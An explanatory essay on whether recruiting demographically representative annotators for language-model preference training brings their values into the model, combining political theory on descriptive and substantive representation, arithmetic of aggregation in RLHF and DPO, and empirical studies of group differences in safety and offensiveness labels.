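# Does demographic representation among annotators produce representation of their values?

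## How annotators' judgments enter a language model, and two meanings of representation

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. It first trains on an enormous body of writing, but a program that only continues text will often ignore instructions, make up facts or repeat abuse. Developers correct this in a second stage of training, for which they pay people, called annotators or raters, to label, score or compare the model's outputs. Developers also employ red teamers, who try to make the model produce harmful output so that the faults they find can be fixed.

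Annotators' choices shape how the model answers everybody, so people inside and outside the industry have urged developers to recruit annotators who resemble the people the model will affect. OpenAI researchers made an early version of this case in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), arguing that where people might disagree about what a model should do, the annotators should include members of the groups it will affect. People who make this proposal usually assume that including a group among the annotators brings the group's values into the model. Whether it does depends on how developers process the annotators' judgments and use them to train the model.

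### From one choice to a changed model

Suppose a user asks for a joke about forgetful old people. The model writes output A, which mocks a confused grandfather, and output B, which politely declines. A 70-year-old annotator picks B. Preference data are records of choices such as this one, showing which of two or more outputs an annotator judged better.

One of the fullest public accounts of what happens next comes from Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, who describe how OpenAI turned its model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Annotators first wrote good answers themselves, and the model trained on those. Then they ranked between four and nine outputs for each prompt. A ranking of four yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, so one person's view of one prompt can supply dozens of comparisons. With comparisons on about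 33,000 prompts, OpenAI trained a reward model, a second model that takes in a prompt and an output and returns a score, r. The difference between two scores gives the probability that an annotator will prefer one output to the other:

P(B over A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(B) − r(A)))

If the two outputs have equal scores, the formula gives a 50% probability of choosing B. If B's score is 2 higher, the probability is about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model so that the formula assigns higher probability to the choices annotators made. The 70-year-old's choice of B raises r(B) slightly relative to r(A). The formula has no term for the annotator, so her age, sex or country can affect the model only through her choice of output.

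In the last step, the language model answered about 31,000 prompts that had no human labels, and the reward model scored the answers in place of the annotators. A reinforcement-learning method called proximal policy optimization (PPO) then shifted the language model towards higher scores, with a penalty for drifting far from its starting point. An annotator's choice about one joke can therefore alter replies to requests that no annotator saw.

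An aggregation rule is the method for turning many people's judgments into one training signal. When several people rate the same output, a developer can follow the majority, take the average, or keep every rating as a separate training example. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared five such rules. OpenAI saved money by having a single annotator label most comparisons. Training the reward model then combined the annotators' judgments by fitting one set of scores to the choices of people who agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

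Many developers have since dropped the separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method, DPO, that trains the language model directly on preference data. It uses the same formula, but r(B) now measures how much more likely the model has become to write B since this training began. The formula still does not include the annotator's identity. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, surveyed the public documents on six model families and found DPO in the reports on Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.

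Red teamers contribute by writing prompts. In Anthropic's early work, as Chalkidis recounts it, crowdworkers tried to draw harmful replies out of the model and marked the more harmful of two, so the same person attacked and judged. The results became preference data. Developers also use red teamers to test a model's safety, and may then have different people write the prompts and judge the replies. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) had 225 red teamers at Google DeepMind hold 8,360 conversations in which they tried to make a model break a given rule, such as its ban on hate speech. Two safety annotators then rated on a four-point scale whether the model had broken the rule. If their ratings differed by two or more points, a third person read their reasons and added another rating. Members of a group can thus influence which faults are found if they work as red teamers, and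 what counts as a fault if they work as safety annotators.

### Three ways to change who counts

A developer who wants a group's judgments to count for more can act when hiring annotators, when assigning the work, or after collecting the data.

A quota reserves a fixed share of places in the annotator pool for members of a group at the hiring stage. Ali and colleagues did something close to this when they recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, aiming for balance across gender, age, ethnicity, politics and country. They then trained models on equal numbers of ratings from each group they compared. A quota raises the group's share of all judgments, including the many that group membership doesn't affect. For example, an older annotator may spend her week comparing summaries of news articles.

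Demographic matching sends an item to raters or red teamers from the group that the item concerns. When a red teamer had tried to make the model insult a particular group, Weidinger and colleagues had members of that group judge the result. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) describes a variant that recruits by experience instead of by census category. Its 104 participants labelled items on immigration, religion, or gender and sexuality, and half of them had direct personal experience of the topic. Matching uses a small number of people where their judgment should matter most, but somebody has to decide whom an item concerns, which is much harder for a question about pension reform than for a joke about forgetful grandfathers.

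Reweighting keeps the same annotators but counts some of their judgments more heavily than others. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that when text disproportionately affects a minority group, they might want to give more weight to the preferences of annotators from that group. The developer then needs a record of who made each judgment and a pool that includes members of the group. If the pool has only two or three members of the group, weighting their judgments heavily treats their personal quirks as the group's position.

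Ouyang and colleagues report that, for legal reasons, OpenAI could not hire contractors based on demographic criteria. Instead, it asked candidates which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech for, and used their answers when selecting contractors.

### Who the annotators have been

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. It chose them partly for how often they agreed with its researchers, with a soft cut-off of 75% agreement on comparing outputs and on flagging sensitive text. Nineteen of them answered a voluntary, anonymous survey. Half were men and 44% were women. About three quarters were under 35, nobody was 65 or older, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. Filipinos and Bangladeshis made up 22% each, and Americans 17%. No respondent identified as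 Indigenous or Middle Eastern.

These figures are uncertain because each respondent accounts for about five percentage points and half the team did not answer. The ethnic categories are also odd. The list shows no South Asian category, although roughly a quarter of respondents were Bangladeshi or Indian, and more than half identified as Southeast Asian. How well a pool of annotators resembles a population depends partly on the categories the survey's designers chose. Since the survey was anonymous, OpenAI could not have used it to reweight anyone's judgments.

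Other early pools had a different make-up but were just as unrepresentative of users. The annotators who answered OpenAI's 2020 survey were more likely to be White and American. Chalkidis reports that Anthropic's annotators in 2022 all lived in the United States and that 68% were White. Weidinger and colleagues note that most red teamers in earlier studies identified as white, heterosexual, cisgender and without disabilities, and that men often outnumbered women.

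Almost nothing is public about the annotators behind recent models. Chalkidis found that OpenAI stopped publishing information on annotators' backgrounds from GPT-4 onwards, and that Meta and Alibaba now get most of their data from models. Academic papers disclose more, but unevenly. For *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues used a language model to extract the details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers on language technology published between 2018 and 2025. The papers gave the recruitment method for 90% of tasks but the annotators' language proficiency for only 24%, and they often left out annotators' social background. Researchers may have considered social background without reporting it, as Kunilovskaya and colleagues point out, but outsiders cannot check.

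*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review, reports that many preference judgments come from a very small pool of people, sometimes the developer's own staff. The review adds that when a model does the judging, decisions are left to that model and whoever writes its prompt. Demographic quotas for annotators would then have little effect. The proposal to diversify the pool therefore concerns the part of training that uses human judgments, and outsiders do not know how large that part is now.

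### Standing for a group and acting for it

Political theorists have long distinguished a group's presence in a decision-making body from what the body does for the group. The standard terms come from Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* lists four views that Pitkin distinguished, two of which matter here. In descriptive representation, representatives share a characteristic, such as sex or caste, with the people they stand for, and are judged by how accurately they resemble those people. In substantive representation, representatives' decisions serve the interests or views of the people they stand for. Pitkin's own definition of representing is substantive, "acting in the interest of the represented, in a manner responsive to them".

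A parliament in which half the members are women represents women descriptively, whatever laws it passes. If women in the country want cheaper childcare and the parliament funds it, the parliament represents them substantively on that question, and so would an all-male parliament that did the same. Similarly, if a fifth of a country's adults are over 65 and a fifth of the annotator pool is too, the pool represents older people descriptively. It represents them substantively only if the trained model handles their questions, and questions about them, the way they want.

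The analogy is loose in one respect, because an annotator has no constituents. A legislator knows that she acts for other people, and they can vote her out. Pitkin's complaint that descriptive representation leaves no room for accountability therefore applies with more force to annotators. An annotator also may not be giving her own opinion. OpenAI, for example, told InstructGPT's annotators to infer what the user intended. Under such an instruction, recruiting more women raises their number in the pool but does not necessarily add their values to the data. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a dataset from 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Its instructions were unusual because they asked annotators for their individual opinions and gave them no external standard to apply.

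### What the evidence has to establish

Descriptive representation among annotators produces substantive representation only if three conditions hold. First, groups must judge outputs differently, because otherwise replacing one group with another changes nothing. Second, that difference must survive the pooling of judgments in training and affect the model's outputs. Third, the changed outputs must be what the group wants, meaning what its members say they prefer when asked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that political scientists have mostly settled for expressed preferences too, because they lack an agreed way to measure interests.

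Evidence for one link is not evidence for another. A table of labels by age group does not show how a trained model behaves, and two models that behave differently may both displease the group in question. The InstructGPT study offers an early hint about how much depends on the particular annotators. Ouyang and colleagues split their annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The reward models predicted the choices of annotators they had trained on 72.4% of the time and those of the left-out group 69.6% of the time, a small loss. But the researchers describe no demographic basis for the split, and all the annotators had passed the same screening, so the result does not show what a pool of quite different people would have done.

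Two terms from the study of legislatures distinguish the last two links. Responsiveness means the output changes when the make-up of the pool changes, and congruence means the output is closer to what members of the group want.

The joke about forgetful old people shows how responsiveness can exist without congruence. Suppose the model declines 10% of requests for jokes about old age, and older people want it to decline the cruellest 15%. The developer adds older annotators to the pool. Whenever they see a cruel joke beside a refusal, they choose the refusal, and the retrained model declines 60% of such requests. The model has responded to the new pool, but it has gone from 5 percentage points away from what older people want to 45. The annotators could not choose a good-natured joke because the model did not offer them one. Congruence can also exist without responsiveness, when everyone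 already wants the same thing.

*The Democratic Deficit in the States* (Lax and Phillips, 2012) found this gap in politics by comparing public opinion with 39 policies across the American states. Policy was highly responsive to opinion, yet it matched what the majority wanted only half the time.

India reserves some elected offices for women or for members of historically excluded castes or tribal peoples. These reserved seats are a useful comparison because some were assigned to places at random or by a fixed rule, which helps researchers separate the effect of who holds the office from the effect of the place that elected them. Researchers have measured these effects for decades.

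## What political theory and the arithmetic of pooling predict

The most developed arguments for giving a group its own representatives concern parliaments, where members can speak as well as vote. Annotators in effect only vote, so only some of these arguments apply to them. How much influence their votes have depends on how the developer combines them, and we can use simple arithmetic to make fairly definite predictions about that influence.

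### The case for presence

In *The Politics of Presence* (1995), the political theorist Anne Phillips made the best-known case that groups long excluded from politics need members of their own in the assembly. In what she calls a politics of ideas, voters choose between programmes, and it doesn't matter who carries out the winning one. She thinks choosing between programmes is not enough for these groups.

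In lectures published as *Democracy and the Representation of Difference and The Politics of Presence* (2000), Phillips ties the argument to how much freedom representatives have. If members of parliament only carry out policies that voters approved in advance, their sex and ethnicity hardly matter. But most voters want politicians to use some judgement, which depends partly on the life a person has led. A parliament drawn from one social group will therefore lean one way on issues that voters did not settle in advance. Phillips accepts that a well-informed agricultural expert could represent farmers' interests. She finds it much less plausible that a male expert on gender could represent women's perspectives, because a perspective belongs to someone in a particular position.

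In *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?* (1999), Jane Mansbridge answers with a "contingent yes". She distinguishes deliberation, in which legislators work out which policies are good and for whom, from aggregation, in which they settle conflicts of interest by counting votes. Aggregation doesn't require representatives who resemble the people they represent, because a right-handed legislator who will lose her seat for neglecting left-handers has reason enough to vote their way. But resemblance can matter in deliberation, because a left-hander on a committee discussing the design of surgical instruments may raise something that nobody else would have thought of.

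According to Mansbridge, shared experience helps most where one group distrusts another. In 1970 Senator Birch Bayh suggested that campaigners for the Equal Rights Amendment, which would have written sexual equality into the US constitution, borrow the wording of an existing amendment. The campaigners distrusted Bayh, whose young male assistant had reportedly called them hysterical, and rejected the wording as too weak. Mansbridge guesses that they might have taken the same advice from a woman senator, and that the amendment would then very probably have passed. She expects shared experience to help because members of a group will tell each other things they wouldn't tell an outsider, and accept advice they wouldn't take from one.

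Shared experience also helps when interests are "uncrystallized", meaning an issue is too new for parties to have taken positions on it. In 1993, when Carol Moseley-Braun was the only Black member of the US Senate, an amendment came up to renew a patent on a design featuring the Confederate flag. She had probably never mentioned the subject in her campaign, but she noticed the flag, objected, and persuaded enough senators to reverse their votes.

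Mansbridge adds two benefits that don't depend on any change in policy. When a group that was once barred from voting has members in office, other people come to see the group as fit to rule, and its own members are more likely to see the government as legitimate.

Mansbridge concedes several drawbacks. Encouraging citizens to think of themselves as members of subgroups may weaken wider loyalties. Voters may also trust a representative who looks like them and stop checking what she does. In *Should Workers Represent Workers?* (2015), Mansbridge adds that attention to legislators' backgrounds can distract citizens from those legislators' ability and desire to promote good policies.

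Presence can also fail to change anything. Mansbridge cites research on New Hampshire in the early 1970s, where most women legislators did not see themselves as acting for women, even though the state had more of them than any other. In Phillips's British example, the share of women in parliament doubled to 18% in 1997, largely because of affirmative action by the Labour Party, and the new government then decided to end special benefits for single parents. The new Labour women had stood on their party's programme, and Phillips asks by what right they could have set their own views against it.

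### The essentialism objection

Mansbridge considers the greatest drawback of reserving places for a group to be essentialism, the assumption that all members of a group share an essential identity that nobody else can have. If only women can represent women, then presumably women can't represent men, and any woman can represent all the others.

An Illinois commission on the status of women may have overlooked Black women's concerns about a law it was considering. The law would have required a man accused of rape to show that the woman had consented. Black women had particular reasons to doubt it, given the history of lynching and the higher conviction rates of Black men. One of the commission's 16 members was a Black woman, and Mansbridge could not tell whether the commission had discussed these concerns.

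Mansbridge replies by basing the case for special representation on a group's history. She asks whether something in the electoral system keeps the group's numbers below what chance would produce, whether its members think they can represent themselves, and whether dominant groups ever deliberately obstructed them. A group that meets these tests has a claim only until the barriers are gone. It should also have several representatives who disagree with one another, so that nobody takes one representative's views for the whole group's. For this reason, Mansbridge dislikes permanent quotas and prefers arrangements that parties can easily change.

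Phillips replies that anyone who refuses to sort people into groups cannot describe disadvantages that work through those groups. She wants more women among the representatives, without claiming that each of them speaks for women. In a comment printed with the lectures, Drude Dahlerup thinks this brings Phillips back to a plain argument from justice, that women should have half the seats because they are half the population, whatever they do in office. One could defend a diverse annotator pool in the same way, but a developer who did so would have no reason to expect the model to change.

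The reply to the essentialism objection works less well for annotators than for legislators. Women in a parliament can disagree in public, but a developer who trains a model on "women's preferences" combines them into one set of scores, which doesn't show where the women disagreed.

### What carries over to annotators

Moseley-Braun won by speaking, and the amendment would have passed if she had only voted against it. An annotator is usually like a senator who can vote but can't speak, because the developer sees that she chose output B over output A but not why. Some projects do use annotators' reasons. Weidinger and colleagues, for example, had a third annotator read the explanations of two who disagreed. But in ordinary preference data, an annotator who notices something the others have missed can't tell them about it.

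The benefits that Mansbridge expects where there is mistrust mostly disappear too, since an annotator has no constituents to confide in her. But Mansbridge also observes that people with a common background read each other's signals easily, so an annotator may still recognise an insult or an in-joke that outsiders would miss. The argument about new issues applies best to annotation, because an annotator asked for her own view can react to something the guidelines don't cover. As in Phillips's argument about party programmes, how much this matters depends on how much the instructions leave to the annotator's judgement.

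Because annotators are anonymous, their presence can hardly change anyone's idea of who is fit to rule. A developer could advertise the diversity of its pool, but Chasalow and Levy (2021) warn in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* that talk of participation can make a system look legitimate even while the system harms the people who took part.

Legislators often follow their own convictions, which Mansbridge calls gyroscopic representation, and economists make the same assumption in citizen-candidate models. But voters chose those legislators partly for their convictions, whereas the people an annotator supposedly represents had no say in choosing her.

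Chasalow and Levy describe a case that resembles annotation more closely than a parliament does. In 1862 an American farming magazine asked readers in every town to select a man of good judgement to estimate the local crops. The US Department of Agriculture soon took over the method. These reporters were supposed to be better judges than other farmers, so they didn't need to be typical. By the 1920s the estimates had proved inaccurate, partly because neighbours misled the reporters, and the department began asking farmers only about their own farms. This method depended heavily on getting answers from typical farmers, and the department eventually turned to random sampling.

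InstructGPT's annotators resembled the early crop reporters because OpenAI told them to infer what the user intended. Annotators who give their own opinions resemble the later farmers, and the case for matching the population applies most directly to these annotators. But as Chasalow and Levy point out, being in the sample gave farmers no power over what the government did with the data.

Bergman, Hendricks and colleagues (2023), in *Representation in AI Evaluations*, question whether matching the population is the right target for the data developers use to test models. They separate the practical value of representation, which is that better tests find more faults, from any right people may have to be included. One of their examples is a program that detects hate speech in Portuguese. A test sample proportional to population would be overwhelmingly Brazilian, and could miss that "bicha"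 is a slur in Brazil but means a queue in Portugal. If Portugal had ten times as many distinct hateful phrases as Brazil, the test might need ten times as many examples from Portugal as from Brazil, despite Portugal's smaller population.

This reasoning applies well to red teamers. Suppose only members of some group would recognise a certain fault, and each has a 10% chance of finding it. With ten of them, there is a 65% chance that at least one will find it, which is enough, however many other red teamers there are. But annotators who compare outputs for training are mostly doing what Mansbridge calls aggregation, where the result depends on the groups' relative numbers.

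### Averages and majority votes

Suppose annotators rate the harmfulness of outputs on a five-point scale, and older annotators' ratings are 0.4 points higher on average than everyone else's. If the developer averages all the ratings, raising the older group's share of the pool from s₀ to s₁ changes the result by

(s₁ − s₀) × gap between the groups.

Tripling the older share from 10% to 30% therefore moves the average by 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 points. If the developer discards outputs that score above 3, the change affects only outputs that were already within 0.08 points of that cutoff. Averaging gives a group influence in proportion to its numbers, but when the gap between groups is modest, a larger share moves the average only slightly.

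Majority voting treats small groups worse. Take an item that every member of a minority would flag as harmful and nobody else would. Three annotators drawn at random look at it, and the majority decides. The item gets flagged only if at least two of the three belong to the minority, which has probability

3s²(1 − s) + s³,

where s is the minority's share of the pool. With a 20% share, the pool flags 10.4% of such items. With 40%, it flags 35.2%.

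Between those two points, majority voting is more responsive than averaging, since a 20-point rise in the minority's share produces a rise of almost 25 points in the percentage of its items that get flagged. But a group that goes from no annotators to 10% of the pool gets only 2.8% of its items flagged. Adding annotators to each item doesn't help, because a larger panel is more likely to reflect the pool's majority. With five annotators per item, a 20% minority gets 5.8% of its items flagged.

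Developers can keep every rating instead of taking a majority vote. Ali and colleagues found that this reduced a model's toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did.

### How preference training magnifies a majority

Preference training starts from the formula that links two outputs' scores to the probability that an annotator will prefer one of them. Suppose 80% of annotators always prefer output B and 20% always prefer output A. Write g for the gap between the scores, r(B) − r(A). The reward model fits the data when

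1 / (1 + e^−g) = 0.8,

which rearranges to e^g = 0.8/0.2 = 4, so g = ln 4, or about 1.39. So far the minority has lost nothing, since anyone who knows the gap can work back to the 80/20 split.

The minority loses out in the next step, when the language model trains to earn high scores. Let p be the probability that it writes B, and suppose that it began by writing A and B equally often. Leaving out a constant, training maximises

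p·g − β[p ln(p/0.5) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/0.5)].

The expression in square brackets measures how far the model has moved from its starting point, and β sets the size of the penalty for moving. The maximum is where the derivative with respect to p equals zero, which gives g = β ln(p/(1 − p)). The odds of B against A are then

p/(1 − p) = e^(g/β) = 4^(1/β).

With β = 1, the odds are 4 to 1, and the model's outputs split as the annotators do. With β = 0.1, a common setting for DPO, the odds are 4 to the power of 10, or about a million to 1, so the model almost never produces the response that the 20% minority prefers.

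Even with a 40% minority, the odds at β = 0.1 are still (0.6/0.4)^10, or about 58 to 1. The table compares the three methods when the two groups always disagree. For the first two methods, the minority flags an item and the majority doesn't. For the third, the minority prefers output A and the majority prefers output B.

| Minority's share of the pool | Average of the flags (flag = 1, no flag = 0) | Items flagged by a majority of three | Replies in which the trained model writes A (β = 0.1) |
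|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 2.8% | 1 in 3.5 billion |
| 20% | 0.20 | 10.4% | 1 in a million |
| 30% | 0.30 | 21.6% | 1 in 4,800 |
| 40% | 0.40 | 35.2% | 1 in 59 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 50% | 1 in 2 |

At 60%, the model would write A in 58 replies out of 59. Almost all the change happens close to the halfway point, so recruiting more women into a pool that is 44% female could reverse the model's behaviour on a question where all women disagree with all men. But if every member of a 10% minority disagrees with everyone else on a question, a quota giving the minority 10% of the annotator places would not help it.

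These figures rest on the strong assumptions that each group is unanimous, only two outputs are possible, the model starts out indifferent between them, and training reaches the optimum. Real groups overlap in their preferences. Suppose that 70% of the minority prefer A and 70% of everyone else prefer B. With a 20% minority in the pool, the odds at β = 0.1 are about 134 to 1 in favour of B. Doubling the minority's share to 40% reduces the odds to about 5 to 1, so the model writes A in about one reply out of six. A quota has more effect here than with unanimous groups because 30% of the people outside the minority also prefer A.

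The result also depends on the original model. If it was ten times as likely to write A as B, the odds in favour of B are a tenth of those the formula gives. At β = 1, the trained model would then still write A most of the time, although four in five annotators voted for B. At β = 0.1, the annotators' majority would outweigh the original model's tendency to write A.

The arithmetic favours demographic matching over quotas. Suppose a group makes up 10% of the annotators and is the subject of 10% of the items. If the developer spreads everyone's work evenly, the group supplies a tenth of the judgments on each kind of item and loses wherever it disagrees with the rest. If its members label only the items about their group, they supply every judgment on those items for the same amount of work. Matching also fits the advice in *Contingent Yes Revisited* (Mansbridge, 2023) that the effort put into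 descriptive representation should vary with the need for it.

### Borda count, and why the choice of outputs matters

With more than two outputs, the majority's preference doesn't always win. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks outputs by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each output by the average probability that an annotator prefers it to the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data, comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, and a reward model flexible enough to give any output any score.

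Suppose a model can answer a request for a joke about old age with a cruel joke, a gentle joke or a refusal. Younger annotators, who make up 60% of the pool, rank the cruel joke first, the gentle joke second and the refusal last. Older annotators rank the gentle joke first, the refusal second and the cruel joke last. The cruel joke wins 60% of its comparisons with each alternative, so it averages 60%. The gentle joke wins 40% of its comparisons with the cruel joke and all of its comparisons with the refusal, so it averages 70%. The highest score therefore goes to the first choice of the older annotators, although they are the minority.

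The gentle joke won only because the developer included all three outputs. If annotators had compared it with just the cruel joke, the cruel joke would have won by 60 to 40. Whoever chooses which outputs to compare can therefore change the result even if the annotators stay the same.

Annotators can also change the outcome by misreporting their preferences. If the younger ones pretend to like the gentle joke least, its average falls to 40% and the cruel joke wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooled preference training gives annotators an incentive to misreport. Paid annotators may not bother, since most of them have little stake in the finished model.

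A comparison also records which output somebody prefers but not how much is at stake for her. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which aids low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less often, which slightly helps the majority but badly hurts the students who need the money.

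This can lower the average benefit as well as the minority's. In an invented example, 80% of users get a benefit of 0.5 from an answer that mentions the grant and 0.6 from one that doesn't, while the other 20% get 1 from the first and 0 from the second. The answer that mentions the grant has the higher average benefit, 0.60 against 0.48, but it loses the vote four to one.

### A perfectly representative pool can still go wrong

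Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, asked how much average benefit users can lose under this kind of training. They define a method's distortion as the best average benefit any model could give its users, divided by the average benefit the trained model gives them. A distortion of 2 means users get half the average benefit that was possible. They look for the worst case over all possible populations.

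They assume that people choose with some randomness. If the benefits of two outputs to a person differ by d, on a scale from 0 to 1, she picks the better one with probability 1/(1 + e^(−κd)), where κ measures how sharply people choose. (The paper calls this quantity β, but it is unrelated to the penalty in the previous calculation.) With κ = 5, somebody with the strongest possible preference follows it 99% of the time, and somebody with a preference a tenth as strong follows it 62% of the time. Pooled choices therefore carry some information about how much people care, because weak preferences produce results close to 50–50. But the relation between strength and probability is a curve, so counting choices doesn't recover the average benefit.

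Gölz and colleagues prove that when each person supplies a single comparison, every training method has a worst-case distortion of at least about κ/2. With κ = 5 the exact bound is 2.53, so no method can guarantee more than about 39% of the best possible average. Standard reward-model training and DPO do worse, with a distortion of at least about κ even when there is no limit on how far the model may move from its starting point. With such a limit, their distortion can grow exponentially in κ, and it is unbounded if the two outputs in a comparison are not chosen independently.

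These are worst cases, and a typical population might lose far less. The result still bears directly on proposals to mirror the population, because the annotators in this setup are a random sample of the users. No quota could make the pool more representative, yet the trained model may still serve its users badly. An average can also hide differences between groups, and *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) examines distortion for each group.

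### Remedies and what they give up

One way to keep the majority's preferred output from appearing in every reply is to raise the penalty β. At β = 1, a 20% minority gets its preferred output in 20% of replies, as calculated above. But the penalty applies to every question, including those on which nearly everybody agrees. If 95% of annotators reject an output as dangerous, a model that was equally likely to produce it or the alternative before training will still produce it in 5% of replies after training at β = 1.

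Developers could instead give a small group's judgments more weight. Bergman and colleagues compare this to tokenism, because it doesn't add the opinions missing from the sample. They also think good representation among annotators may require measures besides diverse hiring, such as tools that let people skip a task or work on it together.

Nash learning from human feedback looks for a mixture of outputs that no other permitted mixture would beat in head-to-head comparisons, so it doesn't need the single score. Gölz and colleagues prove that its worst-case distortion is about κ/2, which matches the lower bound, but this guarantee covers only the average user. When 80% prefer B and 20% prefer A, B wins the head-to-head comparison, and the method moves the model towards B as far as the limit on change allows.

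In *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024), Chakraborty and colleagues try to protect the worst-off group. Their method uses separate rewards for different sets of preferences and, as *MPO* (2025) explains it, trains the language model to raise whichever reward is lowest. If two groups want opposite outputs and their rewards use the same scale, the model does best by writing each output half the time. The majority then gets the output it wants in 50% of replies, whether it is an 80% or a 99% majority.

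Under this rule, recruiting more members of a group gives it no extra weight, though it makes the estimate of what the group wants more reliable. Much more depends on which groups the method recognises, since any recognised group can pull the model towards itself by being dissatisfied. The essentialism objection therefore becomes a practical problem, because somebody, or some algorithm, has to decide where to draw the lines between groups. *MPO* reports practical limitations in both this method and the simpler one of adding up the rewards with chosen weights, and proposes mixing the preferences after training.

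Siththaranjan and colleagues look for disagreement without sorting annotators into groups. Their reward model estimates a range of possible scores for each output, and a wide range suggests that annotators may have been judging by different standards. The method detected the conflict in a dataset where some annotators were told to prefer helpful answers and others to prefer answers that refused harmful requests. When the researchers then had the trained model mark down outputs with widely spread scores, it became much less likely to prefer the harmful replies that users get by tricking a chatbot into breaking its safety rules. This penalty gives any group that strongly objects to an output something close to a veto. The annotators also differed in the instructions they were given, so the test doesn't show whether the method would detect a disagreement between older and younger people.

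## Whether demographic groups label differently, and by how much

The calculations in the previous section used invented gaps between groups. Researchers have looked for real gaps in two ways. Some compare the average labels that several groups give to the same items. Others test how much knowing a person's age, sex, race and education improves predictions of their labels. The two methods seem to give opposite answers, sometimes on the same data.

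### Judging whether a chatbot is safe

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes two collections of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. For the smaller collection, 123 people in the United States each rated all 350 conversations. The researchers aimed for equal numbers in 12 groups, one for each combination of three generations and four racial or ethnic categories. They dropped 19 people for careless work, which left 104 ratings of every conversation. Most annotation projects collect three to five. Each rater answered 16 safety questions about each conversation, and a "yes" to any of them made that rater's rating "unsafe".

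In one conversation, a user proposed looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when the user got back. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, report that 70% of the 23 Black raters called this unsafe, against 36% of the 25 White raters. Their totals imply that about 64% of the remaining raters (Latine, Asian or multiracial) also called it unsafe, so the White raters were the outliers. A majority vote among the Black raters would have labelled the conversation unsafe, but one among the White raters would not. Women and men differed much less, at 61% and 55%.

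Homan and colleagues chose that conversation as an illustration, so it can't show what is typical. To find the general pattern, they analysed both collections together, with 252 raters in the United States and India and 1,340 conversations. A severe rater's 350 labels aren't 350 independent pieces of evidence about her group, so they used a multilevel model, which estimates a separate baseline for each conversation and each rater before estimating what group membership adds.

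Neither race nor gender alone made a clear difference in this model. The model estimated an 89% probability that men and women differed at all, but only a 38% probability that the difference was large. Combinations of race and gender mattered more. East Asian women were about half as likely as White men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely to do so than White men or White women. A developer's quota for "Asian women" would therefore combine two groups that differ from White men in opposite directions.

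Some of the paper's other findings are less reliable. The estimated chance that an Indigenous rater would call a conversation unsafe rose from 20% for conversations that experts judged benign to 53% for those they judged extremely harmful. The rise for White raters was 11 percentage points. But there were only ten Indigenous raters, and they came from peoples as different as Alaska Natives and Pacific Islanders. Age had a strong effect, but the paper is inconsistent about its direction. In the results, older raters give fewer "safe" ratings, while in the discussion, younger raters are more likely to say "unsafe". The models' fixed factors account for 27% to 30% of the variation in ratings, but those factors include the batch a conversation came from or how severe it was, so this is not the share that demographics explain.

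The DICES raters also differed from in-house safety experts, who labelled the same 350 conversations. Aroyo and colleagues found that the experts disagreed with the raters' majority on 34% of them. In nearly all of these cases, the expert called the conversation unsafe and the majority called it safe.

### Offensive comments, polite emails and reading tests

Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, compared demographic groups on several kinds of task. Their dataset, POPQUORN, contains 45,000 labels from 1,484 people whose sex, age and race matched the US population. In one task, 262 people rated how offensive they found Reddit comments, from 1 to 5. For the same comment, Black annotators' ratings were 0.29 points higher on average than White annotators', and people aged 60 to 64 rated comments about half a point higher than people aged 25 to 29. Men and women differed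 by 0.02 points, which was not statistically significant.

Hispanic annotators gave the lowest average ratings of any racial or ethnic group, 0.59 points below those of Black annotators. The White average lay between the two. If a developer replaced White annotators with equal numbers of Black and Hispanic ones, the pool's average rating would hardly change despite the large change in its demographic makeup.

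In another task, 506 people rated the politeness of workplace emails. On average, Black annotators rated them 0.19 points higher than Asian annotators did, and people with college degrees rated them 0.15 points lower than people who had only finished high school. Women rated them 0.04 points lower than men, which is statistically significant but equivalent to only one woman in 25 choosing the next rating down.

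The study probably overstates how certain these gaps are. Its statistical model accounts for some comments being more offensive than others, but not for some annotators being harsher than others, and each annotator supplied about 50 ratings. If habitual harshness explained a tenth of the variation left after accounting for the comment, the real margins of error would be about √(1 + 49 × 0.1), or 2.4, times as wide as the published ones. The difference between Black and Asian annotators' offensiveness ratings would then fall from 4.1 standard errors to 1.7 and no longer be significant. The higher ratings from people in their early sixties and the effect of education on politeness ratings would remain significant.

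Pei and Jurgens also compared their annotators' ratings with the original annotators' scores for the Reddit comments. White annotators' average ratings correlated at 0.66 with the original scores, while Black and Asian annotators' averages correlated at only about 0.4. Pei and Jurgens infer that the original annotators were probably mostly White. But each comment had fewer than nine ratings, and in a sample that mirrors the US population, perhaps six of those came from White annotators and one from a Black annotator. An average of six ratings contains much less noise than a single rating. Given how weakly the annotators agreed with one another, this difference in noise would reduce a correlation of 0.66 to about 0.42 even if Black and White annotators held identical views.

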